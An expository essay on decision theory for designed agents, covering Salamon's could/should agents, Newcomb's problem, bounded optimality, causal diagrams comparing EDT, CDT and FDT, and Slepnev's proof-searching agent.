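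Choosing policies can be very valuable on its own, including to a maker who follows evidential decision theory (EDT). In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail, an agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher asks for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The request explains this rule. An EDT agent that gets the request pays, because paying would mean there is no scandal, and it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million.

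Now let someone who follows EDT design the agent before any request arrives. Her choice of design is no evidence about the scandal, so she compares the expected losses:

An agent that pays: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

An agent that refuses: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

She builds an agent that refuses, although she would pay if the request came to her. So at step 2 she has to copy into Joe the reasoning she uses as a designer. If she copied the reasoning she would use on receiving the request, Joe would pay.

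### Why the regress of makers is harmless

Joe's decision rule depends on his maker's rule, and hers depends on whatever made her. Salamon accepts this regress but calls it non-vicious. A regress is vicious if you would have to finish infinitely many steps before you could take the first one. Here, you can work out what any maker with a given rule and a given picture of the world would build without knowing where her rule came from. Salamon proposed asking, for various pairs of rules X and Y, when agents with rule X would build agents with rule Y.

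Under the policy-equivalence assumption, the rules also stop changing after one generation. Suppose Joe can build an agent called Jill. Building her is one of his actions, so he builds whichever Jill his maker's preferred policy calls for. If his maker follows a causal decision rule, Joe follows a different one, but he and all his descendants rank policies as the maker did when she designed him, and they inherit the maker's mistakes.

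This reasoning doesn't settle which decision theory the maker should follow. A causal maker and an updateless maker build different Joes for boxes that a predictor has already filled, and each approves of the Joe she builds. The chain of makers also has to begin somewhere. Salamon asks how evolution, which follows no decision theory, produced people who roughly weigh their options. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, suggest that only the processes that write an agent's initial program, such as programmers, exercise genuine choice. They add that programmers are also part of the environment, so the environment's initial conditions ultimately generate the agent.

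### Why the maker leaves the thinking to Joe

So far, the argument shows only that a deliberating Joe is no worse than any other. A maker with unlimited time could work out the best policy herself and build it into Joe. That Joe would act exactly like the deliberating one, so by the policy-equivalence assumption he would be worth just as much. Salamon acknowledges that deliberation gives Joe an advantage only when computation is limited.

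Suppose each of Joe's observations consists of the answers to 30 yes/no questions, and he has to respond yes or no. There are 2³⁰ possible observations, about 1.07 billion. If working out the best response to each one takes a second, filling in a complete table takes 34 years. If Joe instead works out each response when he needs it, and meets 100 observations a day for ten years, he spends about four days thinking in total. Salamon points out that in a game of chess, such an agent knows which move it has to answer and can concentrate on that.

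With 30 questions, Joe could store every answer. A list in a fixed order needs one bit per observation, or about 134 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. With 60 questions, the list would take up about 144 million gigabytes. The maker's time and Joe's memory are therefore separate constraints. If she had unlimited time, she should wire in the answers to the 30-question version, because looking up an answer is faster than working it out. With 60 questions, she would probably have to give Joe a way to compute his answers, however much time she had.

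Joe saves this work only if he can consider one observation at a time. If a predictor responds to what he would have done on other observations, he has to compare whole policies, and with 2³⁰ observations and two actions there are 2 to the power of 1.07 billion policies. Counterfactual mugging is still easy, because only heads and tails are linked, but Joe would have a much harder time if he didn't know which observations were linked. The computational case for deliberation is therefore weakest in the kind of problem UDT was designed for.

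Sometimes the maker can avoid both the table and the deliberation by finding a good short rule. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) gives the example of mazes without loops, where an agent that follows the left wall always reaches the end. It doesn't need to compare routes or remember any particular maze.

Thinking may also cost more than it brings in. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, let the decision maker choose a program M, and let utility depend on the program's complexity as well as its output. Complexity can mean running time, memory or even how hard the program is to find. In simplified notation, the expected utility of a program is

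EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, output of M, complexity of M)

where the sum runs over states of the world s and inputs t. In their main example, you see a number and earn $1,000 for saying correctly whether it is prime. You lose $1,000 if you are wrong, and you can pass for $1. They expect many people to pass on all but the easiest numbers.

Whether Joe should pass depends on where the numbers come from. If half of them are prime and he can't tell which, guessing earns nothing on average, so passing is better by a dollar. But if someone draws the numbers at random from those below 2⁴⁰, as in the formal version of the example, fewer than 4 percent are prime. A Joe who always answers "not prime" then earns about $925 per question. A perfect test for primes would add about $75, so the maker should include it only if running it costs less than that.

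The maker also has to form beliefs about what a program will output, and the output is a mathematical fact. Halpern and Pass handle this by allowing "impossible" states in which, for example, a composite number counts as prime. So the maker faces Salamon's puzzle about impossible alternatives too. She can't avoid it by working out all of Joe's outputs in advance, because she is building him to save herself that work.

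But she can do part of the thinking and leave the rest to Joe. Halpern and Pass describe a safe that contains a valuable secret and has a combination of 40 binary digits. You learn nothing about the secret from the first 20 digits, so by the usual calculation they are worthless. Yet knowing them reduces the number of combinations you may have to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million. A maker who gives Joe those 20 digits makes his problem manageable without giving him an action or a policy.

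### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, had analysed the designer's problem 14 years before Salamon's posts. They distinguish an agent function, which gives an action for every history of observations and is what Salamon calls a policy, from the agent program that produces it on a particular machine. Many policies are out of reach because no program on that machine could produce the actions in time. They write Feasible(M) for the set of policies that some program can produce on machine M, and define two standards:

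Perfectly rational: the policy f with the highest V(f), out of all policies

Bounded-optimal: the program l with the highest V(l, M), out of all programs that M can run

V is the expected utility over the environments that the designer thinks possible. A chess program could find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock. No program plays perfectly under tournament conditions. But at least one of the programs that fit on a given computer must have the best expected results, so a designer can aim for bounded optimality knowing that some program achieves it.

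A designer could have Joe choose the best computation for each decision as it comes up, but choosing a computation also takes time and is often harder than the original decision. If the designer settles the program in advance, Joe doesn't have to decide how long to spend choosing a computation.

Their worked example is a machine that sorts letters and must finish each one before the next arrives. They illustrate their formula with the numbers below. Quality is the expected reward from acting on a procedure's recommendation. For the last column, they assume that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds.

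| Procedure | Running time | Quality | Chance of finishing in time | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

The slow procedure gives the best answers, but the medium one earns more. Running all three in order, and using the best answer available when the next letter arrives, also earns 0.25. If the letter always arrived after exactly eight seconds, the slow procedure would be best. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the best program of this kind is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

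They treat each procedure as a black box, so it could be a table, a neural network or a search through alternatives. In their view, an agent's behavior matters first, and the agent may not need to think at all. Bounded optimality therefore supports building a deliberating Joe only if a deliberating program scores highest on his machine.

It also leaves out the maker's own effort. Even a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian say they are not ready to name the best one for chess. Salamon's maker leaves the thinking to Joe partly because she doesn't have time to do it all herself. She can't search through all those programs either, so she will have to settle for one she knows how to write.

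Recent work still relies on the computational argument. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent generally can't compute the best policy for all possible futures, so it has to work out what to do as it goes, including how much computation, money and human attention to spend on each decision. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) contrasts limited agents with AIXI, a theoretical ideal that maximises expected reward over every computable environment without accounting for how much computation this takes.

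### When the wiring matters

If the heat from Joe's computing affects the outcome as much as his actions do, the policy-equivalence assumption fails and his maker may be wrong to build a could/should agent. Suppose Joe controls the cooling for a very cold experiment. With each second of thought, he finds settings that remove another 3 joules of heat, but his processor adds 5, so the best Joe for this job is one that doesn't think. Salamon suggests that such cases could become common in a distant future where matter is organised to compute close to the physical limits of efficiency, because the side effects of computing might then matter more relative to its output.

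The policy-equivalence assumption can accommodate delay more easily than heat. Russell and Subramanian's policies specify when an agent acts as well as what it does, and an agent that is still thinking takes no action at that moment. A Joe who answers too late therefore has a worse policy, and the assumption can still hold, but heat affects the world without being part of the policy.

The maker may not notice that the assumption has failed. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that could overheat if it computes too much. They doubt whether a causal reasoner can account for this with a model that represents the agent's action as a single item and leaves out the transistors. Salamon's condition depends on what the maker believes, since deliberation loses its appeal if the maker's model of the world includes important effects of Joe's design other than those of his policy. A maker whose model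 omits the heat from Joe's computation will still build him to deliberate, and that heat will warm the experiment.

A being that reads thoughts also violates the assumption. In the Alphabetical Box, such a being spares the child only if the chooser doesn't weigh consequences, so a maker who expects to meet it should build a Joe who automatically picks the first letter of the alphabet. The maker still weighs the consequences herself when she chooses that design.

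Orseau and Ring do without the policy-equivalence assumption altogether. In their model, the environment runs the agent's program, holds its memory and can overwrite either. The maker chooses only the initial program, which can be at most l bits long:

Best Joe = the initial program of at most l bits with the highest V

V is now the expected utility of everything that follows, including any heat, delay or damage. One example uses a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, as in John Conway's Game of Life. Joe starts as a square of cells and scores a point for every step in which a certain pattern inside him, his "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy it. The best initial program may have to learn about its surroundings to protect the heart, but the definition doesn't require it to deliberate or to represent what it is scored on.

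This approach accounts for every side effect of thinking by including it in V. But it gives a maker little practical help, because calculating V requires detailed knowledge of how the environment works, and Orseau and Ring admit that we understand little about that. No design can be best in every environment either, because for each agent they describe an environment that recognises its code, gives it no reward and rewards all other agents.

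The simpler picture remains standard in much of machine learning. In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards without building an explicit model of the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) write in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the usual theory of this kind of learning treats agents as decoupled from their environment.

### Two agents that read each other's policies

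Salamon simplified the problem by assuming that Joe has finite lists of possible inputs and outputs. The assumption doesn't work if Joe plays the prisoner's dilemma against a rival and each of them sees the other's whole policy before moving.

Suppose the rival can only always cooperate or always defect. Joe then has four policies, because he can give either response to each of the rival's two. If the rival can respond to each of Joe's four policies, it has 16 policies, and Joe then has 65,536. An agent that can respond in any way to n policies has 2ⁿ policies of its own, and 2ⁿ is always larger than n. So if both agents could respond in any way to all of the other's policies, each would need more policies than the other, which is impossible.

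Even with infinitely many policies, a pool of agents can't contain every possible way of responding to its members. It would have to include an agent, called Contrary, that responds to each member by doing the opposite of what that member does against a copy of itself. Against its own copy, Contrary would have to cooperate if it defects and defect if it cooperates, so no such agent can exist.

One possible way to avoid the contradiction is to let agents cooperate with some probability, and to require that a small change in one agent changes the other's response only slightly. If an agent cooperates with its own copy with probability p, Contrary cooperates with that agent with probability 1 − p. Contrary can then cooperate with its own copy half the time. Scott Garrabrant asked in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017) whether some space of agents could include every continuous way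 of responding to its own members.

Later that year, Garrabrant (2017) asked for a stronger property. A space with this property would include, for example, an agent that cooperates with each other agent with the same probability that the other cooperates with it. In 2020, someone posting as Rupert announced a negative answer to the original question in *Scott Garrabrant’s problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*. The proof uses the standard axioms of set theory. It would also rule out the stronger property, since any space with that property would answer the original question positively. Rupert also offers a workaround that uses two different topologies, meaning two notions of which agents are close to each other.

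Real programs never face the full paradox, because a machine can run only some of the policies that can be defined. Limits on computation can even make the players better off. If two agents without such limits play a fixed number of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is to defect. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman, which shows that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine with limited memory, meaning that its number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Two makers who limit their agents' memory could therefore each earn more than two who don't.

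### Work since the unfinished series

Salamon planned to cover which could/should agents would build which others and what sort of counterfactuals they should use, but wrote only the first three posts of the series. Others have since taken up a related question, which Garrabrant raised in 2019. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* describes it as whether systems that behave like agents must also have an agent's internal structure, usually including some kind of search. Salamon had asked why a maker would choose that structure. In the later question, the maker could be a training process that selects only for good behaviour, and deliberation might appear without anyone choosing it.

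Altair proposes starting with a large class of policies and keeping only those that do well in many environments and have short descriptions. A lookup table would soon exceed any length limit, because it needs a row for every sequence of observations and so grows exponentially with time. Altair hopes that the remaining policies will contain a model of the world, a planning module and some representation of values. A team of seven worked on this for a few months in 2024 without reaching a theorem or even an exact conjecture, and Altair says a disproof would be as exciting as a proof. Their setting also keeps the agent separate from its environment, so the results would not cover a Joe whose thinking itself affects the environment, for example by giving off heat.

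So far, only the world model has much mathematical support, which comes from the theorems on recovering such a model from an agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends these theorems to agents that choose partly at random, although the recovered model is less accurate.

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculates how small a lookup table can be. If you test a program on 1,000 inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different, a table that stores every pair has 2,000 entries and takes up about 21,900 bits even with the most efficient coding. A shorter program that gets all 1,000 answers right can't be a table of this kind. The bound doesn't apply to a list of answers in a fixed order, which stores no inputs and can be smaller.

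Proving that a program isn't a table also doesn't prove that it deliberates, since a program that just follows the left wall would pass the same test. One reader objected that nearly all real programs mix tables with calculation, and that the choice of algorithm matters more. Harwood replied that the distinction helps predict what a program will do on untested inputs. A table that matches a deliberating program on every tested input has no entry for a new one. This gives Joe's maker another reason to have him deliberate, since she is unlikely to have thought of everything he will meet.

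## Three ways to represent an agent's options in a causal diagram

A Joe who weighs his options has to estimate what would happen if he took each one, so his maker has to give him a method. In the last of the three posts, Salamon borrows one from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's causal diagrams represent a situation as a set of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. The probabilities for each variable depend only on its parents, the variables with arrows leading into it.

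Salamon's example is a beach. The season affects whether it is sunny, and the sun and the day of the week affect how many people come:

season → sun → number of beach-goers

day of the week → number of beach-goers

Suppose you want to know whether more people would have come to the beach if last Wednesday had been sunny. You leave the day at Wednesday, set the sun variable to "sunny" and cut the arrow from the season to the sun variable. You then recalculate the number of beach-goers, using the same probabilities as before for everything you haven't set.

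You cut the arrow because making something happen is different from seeing it happen. Suppose summer and winter are equally likely, and the sun shines on 80 percent of summer days and 20 percent of winter days. If you see that it is sunny, the chance that it is summer rises from 50 to 80 percent. If you could make it sunny, the chance would stay at 50 percent. Pearl calls making it sunny an intervention and writes it as do(sunny).

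A reader pointed out that Pearl distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals, and that Salamon's method computes only interventions. "If I take an aspirin now, will my headache go away?" is about an intervention. "I took an aspirin and my headache went away, but would I still have it if I hadn't?" is about a counterfactual, because it combines what happened with a supposition that contradicts it. To answer the question about last Wednesday, you would also need to use what you know about that day. If roadworks kept people away from the beach, the roadworks would still have been there had the day been sunny.

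This correction matters less for an agent that is deciding what to do next. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), a paper on models that predict the results of actions, notes that planning requires answers about interventions, but that ordinary conditional probabilities give the same answers if the agent takes the full state of the world into account and nothing unobserved affects both its action and the outcome. EDT and CDT agree under those conditions, but they disagree in Newcomb's problem because whatever the predictor detected about you affects both its prediction and your choice.

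### Newcomb's problem drawn three times

Pearl's method doesn't determine which variable should stand for the agent's choice. Salamon describes three candidates, and each gives a different kind of could/should agent.

An action agent sets its own physical action:

prediction → contents of the opaque box → money

action → money

No arrow leads from the action to the prediction, so setting the action doesn't change the chance that the opaque box is full. An agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) reasons this way and takes both boxes.

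An action agent has to treat its action as unrelated to the prediction, which can give it badly wrong expectations, as Yudkowsky complains in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Suppose half of all players take one box and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, so that half of the opaque boxes are full. An agent that relied on this 50 percent figure would expect $501,000 from taking both boxes, although people who take both get $11,000 on average. The mistake needn't affect the choice, though. A causal reasoner who knows what causal reasoners do can conclude that the opaque box is probably empty and still get $1,000 more by taking both.

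An innards agent sets the physical circuitry between its inputs and its outputs:

innards → prediction → contents of the opaque box → money

innards → action → money

The predictor scanned this circuitry, so changing it changes both the prediction and the action. The agent therefore takes one box, using the same calculation as a causal reasoner that can edit its code before the scan. But the innards agent does this calculation even when the boxes are in front of it, by working out what different circuitry would have caused.

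The answer can depend on how far back the agent imagines the change. One reader described a predictor that looks only at the colour of a dot on your forehead. A red dot has always marked a disorder that makes people take one box, and everyone with a blue dot has a working brain and takes both. If you have a blue dot, taking both boxes seems obviously right. Someone replied that an innards agent might still take one, if it imagined itself with different innards before the predictor learned what the dots meant. If the predictor had studied enough copies of that agent, it might have adopted another rule.

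An algorithm-output agent sets the result of the abstract computation that it runs:

output of the computation → prediction → contents of the opaque box → money

output of the computation → action → money

This agent's calculation is the same as the innards agent's, so it also takes one box. But the variable it sets is a mathematical fact, and supposing that fact were different means supposing something logically impossible.

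Yudkowsky argues that causal diagrams need such variables anyway. His example is two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both about to compute 123 × 456. You know exactly how each was set up, but you haven't done the multiplication. In an ordinary causal diagram, if you know all the causes of two events and neither affects the other, learning about one should give you no information about the other. Yet if you learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you can be confident that the one on Venus does too. Yudkowsky concludes that the diagram is missing a common parent, the answer to the multiplication.

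This is a good argument for including mathematical facts in a diagram that represents what you know. It doesn't show that an agent should choose as if it were determining one of those facts. A causal decision theorist can accept the extra variable and still treat the action as what the agent sets.

### An opponent that cannot scan you

Salamon uses a one-round prisoner's dilemma against Clippy, the paperclip maximiser, to distinguish the innards agent from the algorithm-output agent. Clippy runs the same algorithm as the agent but can't examine it. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

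The action agent defects, as a causal reasoner does against a copy it can no longer affect. The innards agent also defects, because its circuitry has no physical effect on what Clippy does. It would cooperate only if having cooperative innards caused Clippy to cooperate, for instance because Clippy could scan them. The algorithm-output agent cooperates because it treats both moves as effects of one output, which makes cooperating worth 2 and defecting worth 1.

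The algorithm-output agent doesn't have to be certain that Clippy runs its algorithm. If c is the probability that it does, and Clippy otherwise cooperates with probability p regardless, the two options are worth:

Cooperate: 2c + (1 − c) · 2p

Defect: c + (1 − c) · (2p + 1)

Cooperating is better by 2c − 1, so with these payoffs the agent should cooperate whenever c is above one half.

Clippy is a better test of the diagrams than Newcomb's problem, because a causal reasoner may have its own reasons to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by asking how a predictor could work. A realistic one would use statistical patterns in how people choose, and Neal thinks you should then take both boxes. But Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts. If a simulated person is conscious, you can't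 tell whether you are the participant or the simulation, and if you are the simulation, your choice physically causes the prediction.

Let s be the chance that you are the simulation, and suppose you care about the participant's winnings either way. Taking one box then gains s × $1,000,000 and costs (1 − s) × $1,000, so it is better when s is above 1/1,001. An action agent could therefore take one box without any mathematical variable in its diagram. This reasoning doesn't help against Clippy, who isn't simulating anyone. Neal holds that it is right to defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

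### When two computations count as the same

To draw the third diagram, someone has to decide which things depend on the output of the agent's computation. In *What Program Are You?* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson objected that no physical object runs a unique program. If you treat the laws of physics as your program and everything else as its data, you should choose as if you controlled every object in the universe. If you treat each physical state as a separate program, you control only yourself at this moment. There are countless ways to divide program from data between these extremes, and which one you use can change what you should do.

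Yudkowsky replied that the agent doesn't have to pick one description. When a calculator shows 6 after you enter 3 + 3, you can take this as a fact about a sum, about that type of circuit or about even numbers. Sound reasoning from any of these leads to compatible conclusions about other calculators. Similarly, the agent supposes that the formula that defines its choice has a certain output, then works out what else follows. Mathematicians reasoned like this when they knew that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem but hadn't proved either.

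Dai suggested the prisoner's dilemma as a case where the description does matter. If the players run the same program on different data, as you and Clippy would if your goals counted as data, it is unclear whether you control both moves or only your own. Yudkowsky answered that you would face the same difficulty if you were watching two other agents and learned what one of them had done, so the problem belongs to a general theory of reasoning about mathematics. That may be right, but an agent couldn't use such a theory to decide whether to cooperate with Clippy until someone had developed it.

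Dai also proposed treating the division into program and data as an input to the theory, like the agent's prior. A designer normally makes this division while writing the agent, so Joe can take it as given. Joe then knows what his own program is, but he still needs a way to tell which of the other programs he meets are similar enough to share a variable with his.

Observing that two systems agree isn't enough to show that they are linked by what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. They imagine two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. But if the answer to a sum were different, both displays would be different, and this second relation is subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that learning how to discover it from observation and experiment is perhaps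 the largest open problem for FDT.

Researchers who work with real systems use cruder measures. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34 percent of the time, so an agreement rate of 50 percent is only about 16 points above chance. Even models with a high agreement rate may still choose differently in the game they are about to play.

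Meulemans and colleagues offer a formal measure that comes in degrees. Write π for an agent's policy and ν for its environment, which may contain other agents. The degree of functional similarity is

log [P(π, ν) / (P(π) · P(ν))]

where P is the agent's prior. If you think you are equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, and that your opponent will certainly match you, the fraction is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. With logarithms to base 2, that makes one bit. If you think the opponent's policy has nothing to do with yours, the measure is zero. They prove that a prior that favours simple worlds always gives a positive average, because a world with similar agents in it has a shorter description than one where every agent is different.

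These agents treat their own actions as evidence about the world, so they can cooperate with a copy without anyone deciding which computations share a variable. The measure alone doesn't give them a reason to cooperate, because an opponent certain to do the opposite of what the agent does would also score one bit. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the formula captures any link between policy and environment, whatever its source. Their agents reason as EDT does, and they set FDT aside as too hard to formalise in their framework. Their approach therefore avoids the problem of the pink calculators by not distinguishing the two kinds of link.

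### When the hardware makes a mistake

A cosmic ray can change what a calculator displays without changing what 123 × 456 equals. One of Salamon's readers asked how an algorithm-output agent could allow for this. If the error occurs after the computation has finished, Pearl's diagrams can already represent it, because they assume that each variable has its own unobserved background factor, which can include the chance of an error. In Yudkowsky's version, two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, and we would treat all three as noisy reports of a single answer.

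Such errors hardly affect Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor knows exactly what your computation returns, but your hand does the opposite 1 percent of the time. Outputting "one box" then earns $1,000,010 on average, because you sometimes take the extra $1,000 by accident, and outputting "both boxes" earns $990.

An error in the middle of the computation is harder to represent, because the agent may run a different algorithm from the one the predictor modelled. The reader suggested a "selector" variable, through which the agent's physical state determines which computation it runs. Another reader objected that if the agent makes its choice at the selector, only the physical state connects that choice to the prediction, which makes the agent an innards agent. The first reader later described the task as setting a variable without knowing which variable you are setting. A natural approach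 is to draw a diagram for each computation you might be running and weight the results by their probabilities. Against Clippy, this gives the formula with c again. A small risk of error lowers c slightly, and a well-built agent still cooperates.

The agent might also only be able to approximate the formula that is supposed to define its choice, as will normally be true of any agent with limited time. In 2009 Yudkowsky called it an open problem whether such an agent should reason about the formula or about its own approximation.

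### Six decision rules

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses these choices to classify decision theories. It gives each variable in a causal diagram an extra parent that represents the mechanism behind it. For the agent's action D, this parent is the policy π, which determines how the agent responds to what it observes. The prediction depends on the policy and not directly on the action.

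This last step avoids a loop when the boxes are transparent. The prediction affects what you see, which affects what you do. If what you do also affected the prediction, the arrows would form a loop. Someone could also decide to take one box only when the million is missing, so no prediction of their choice could come true. Drescher's predictor avoids both problems because it responds only to what you would do on seeing a full box.

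The rules then differ in two ways. An evidential rule conditions on the choice, a causal rule intervenes on it in a diagram of physical causes, and a functional rule intervenes on it in a diagram that includes logical dependence. Each can also be updating or updateless. With U for utility, the expected values are:

| | Evidential | Causal and functional |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | E[U given D and the observations] | E[U given do(D) and the observations] |
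| Updateless | E[U given π] | E[U given do(π)] |

Causal and functional rules have the same formulas but use different diagrams. MacDermott and colleagues compare the six rules on Newcomb's problem, on the transparent version when you see the million, and on a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code:

| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
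| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updating FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, agents using any of the three updating rules take both boxes, and agents using any of the three updateless rules take only one. FDT's answer therefore comes from its updatelessness, not its unusual notion of dependence. The twin case shows the effect of that notion alone. Your twin is unaffected if changing your policy means changing how the source code compiles on your own machine, but changes too if it means changing how that code compiles everywhere.

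Updateless CDT behaves like Salamon's innards agent in the first and last problems. In the transparent version, they behave alike only if the innards agent doesn't first condition on seeing the million. If it did, it would treat the contents of the box as settled when comparing different innards, and would take both boxes.

In practice, the diagram FDT needs is harder to learn than the ones the causal rules need. To learn CDT's diagram, you could in principle find agents like yourself, assign them actions at random and record what they receive, as long as the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. Nobody knows how to run such an experiment on the logical variable in FDT's diagram. Updateless EDT needs only observations of similar agents, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They expect the two to disagree only on cases like the smoking lesion,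 which some philosophers consider poorly defined. But this exception is serious, because such cases are the main reason people reject EDT.

### Which agent a designer would choose

The classification helps show which of these agents Joe's maker would choose. Because she compares policies, she will want an updateless Joe if predictors may respond to what he would have done. She will choose updateless EDT if she follows EDT, and FDT if she follows FDT. Both agents cooperate with Clippy when she thinks Clippy's choice is linked closely enough to Joe's.

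None of the six rules exactly suits a designer who follows CDT. If Clippy already exists, nothing she builds can affect its move, so she wants a Joe who defects, as updateless CDT does. But if she is about to build two Joes who will play each other, her design causes both their moves, and she wants them to cooperate. Updateless CDT gets this wrong, because each Joe would consider changing only his own policy. The variable she cares about is further back than Joe's innards, at her own act of designing him:

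design → first Joe's move → money

design → second Joe's move → money

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policy-maker who can decide which theory a whole population will follow, for example through education. In Sjölander's diagram of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from a person's decision theory to the prediction. Let x be the small prize and z the large one, and let Δ be the increase in the chance of a two-box prediction when people follow CDT instead of EDT. If their beliefs are accurate and the predictor is good enough that EDT leads them to take one box, then:

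Average gain from CDT over EDT = x − zΔ

CDT is better only if Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the predictor goes only by age and education, teaching people CDT doesn't affect its forecasts, so the policy-maker should teach CDT. If the predictor can detect even a little of the difference the theory makes, EDT does better. The result depends only on ordinary causation, so a policy-maker who follows CDT can accept it. It also applies to any other theory that makes everyone choose alike, so it doesn't distinguish FDT from EDT here.

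In some situations, every designer should build an agent that follows CDT. A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a prisoner's dilemma in which you submit a program to play against Omega's programs, which all use timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT. Omega's programs have access to your program's source code but can't tell whether their opponent is your program or another TDT program, and the two are equally likely. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

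If you submit a CDT program, it will defect. Omega's programs can expect 2.5 from cooperating, since half their opponents will cooperate too, and they calculate that defecting would yield only 1. So they cooperate, and your program gets 6, whereas a TDT program would have got 5. The reader concluded that a designer who follows TDT should submit a CDT program, and that a TDT agent would rewrite itself before such a game if it could, so TDT isn't reflectively consistent.

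Yudkowsky replied that the case falls outside the problems for which he claimed consistency, because Omega's programs respond to both your program's choice and how that choice depends on theirs. He also suggested that Omega's programs might defect whenever someone submits a CDT program, to discourage such submissions. Your CDT program would then get 1, and you would do better to submit TDT. Whether that threat works depends on whether you choose your submission in response to their policy or they choose their policy in response to your submission. Yudkowsky described the question of who goes first, when agents reason about each other in this way, as another open problem.

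## A program that proves what follows from each of its possible outputs

An algorithm-output agent has to know what else would be different if its computation returned another output. In the causal diagrams, someone had to draw those connections by hand. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, proposed in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) that an agent could find them by proving theorems.

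The proposal involves two deterministic programs. One, agent(), returns a number that stands for an action. The other, world(), calls agent() and returns a payoff. The agent can read the source code of both programs, so the only things it doesn't know are those it hasn't worked out yet. Here is Newcomb's problem, with 1 for taking the opaque box alone and 2 for taking both:

```
def world():
    clear = 1000
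    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + clear
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the choice. Both calls run the same program, so they return the same number. The agent itself does three things:

1. It goes through every proof up to some fixed length and lists the theorems of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U".
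2. It finds the theorem with the highest U.
3. It returns the A from that theorem.

If agent() = 1, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 and world() returns that amount. If agent() = 2, the opaque box is empty and world() returns $1,000. Both proofs are short and use only the code of world(). The agent returns 1 and gets $1,000,000.

A reader asked why the agent needs proofs when it could replace each call to agent() with 1, run world(), and then do the same with 2. Slepnev admitted that proofs add little in a case this simple. They help when world() contains a copy of the agent written in different code. Suppose the prediction comes from such a copy, agent2(), which provably returns the same number as agent(). An agent that replaced only the calls to agent() would treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes. The proof-searching agent can prove that the two programs agree, and it takes only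 one box. *Controlling Constant Programs*, a later LessWrong post, points out that world() has no parameters, so its code alone determines its output, and the agent has to infer how that output depends on its action. The proof search finds the connections in the algorithm-output diagram by itself, as long as they have proofs within the length limit.

### Reasoning from a false supposition

The agent is deterministic and returns 1, so "agent() = 2" is false. In formal logic a false supposition implies anything, so it is true that if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000,000,000. An agent that proved this would return 2 and receive $1,000.

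The agent can't prove that returning 2 yields a billion if its formal system proves only true statements. If it did, and a billion was the highest payoff on its list, it would return 2, world() would return 1,000, and the theorem would be false. The same reasoning applies to any theorem at the top of the list, because the agent makes the theorem's "if" clause true by acting on it. The agent also can't derive a contradiction during the search, because that would let it prove arbitrarily high payoffs for every action.

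The agent can't follow this argument itself. That would require it to prove that its own formal system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. After finding the two theorems about Newcomb's problem, the agent can't rule out a further proof that returning 2 yields more, so it can't conclude in advance that it will return 1. This gives a deterministic program a usable "could", because it can work out what follows from each output without discovering that all but one are impossible. Slepnev accepted a reader's description of the post as a formal version of Yudkowsky's account of "could" as reachability.

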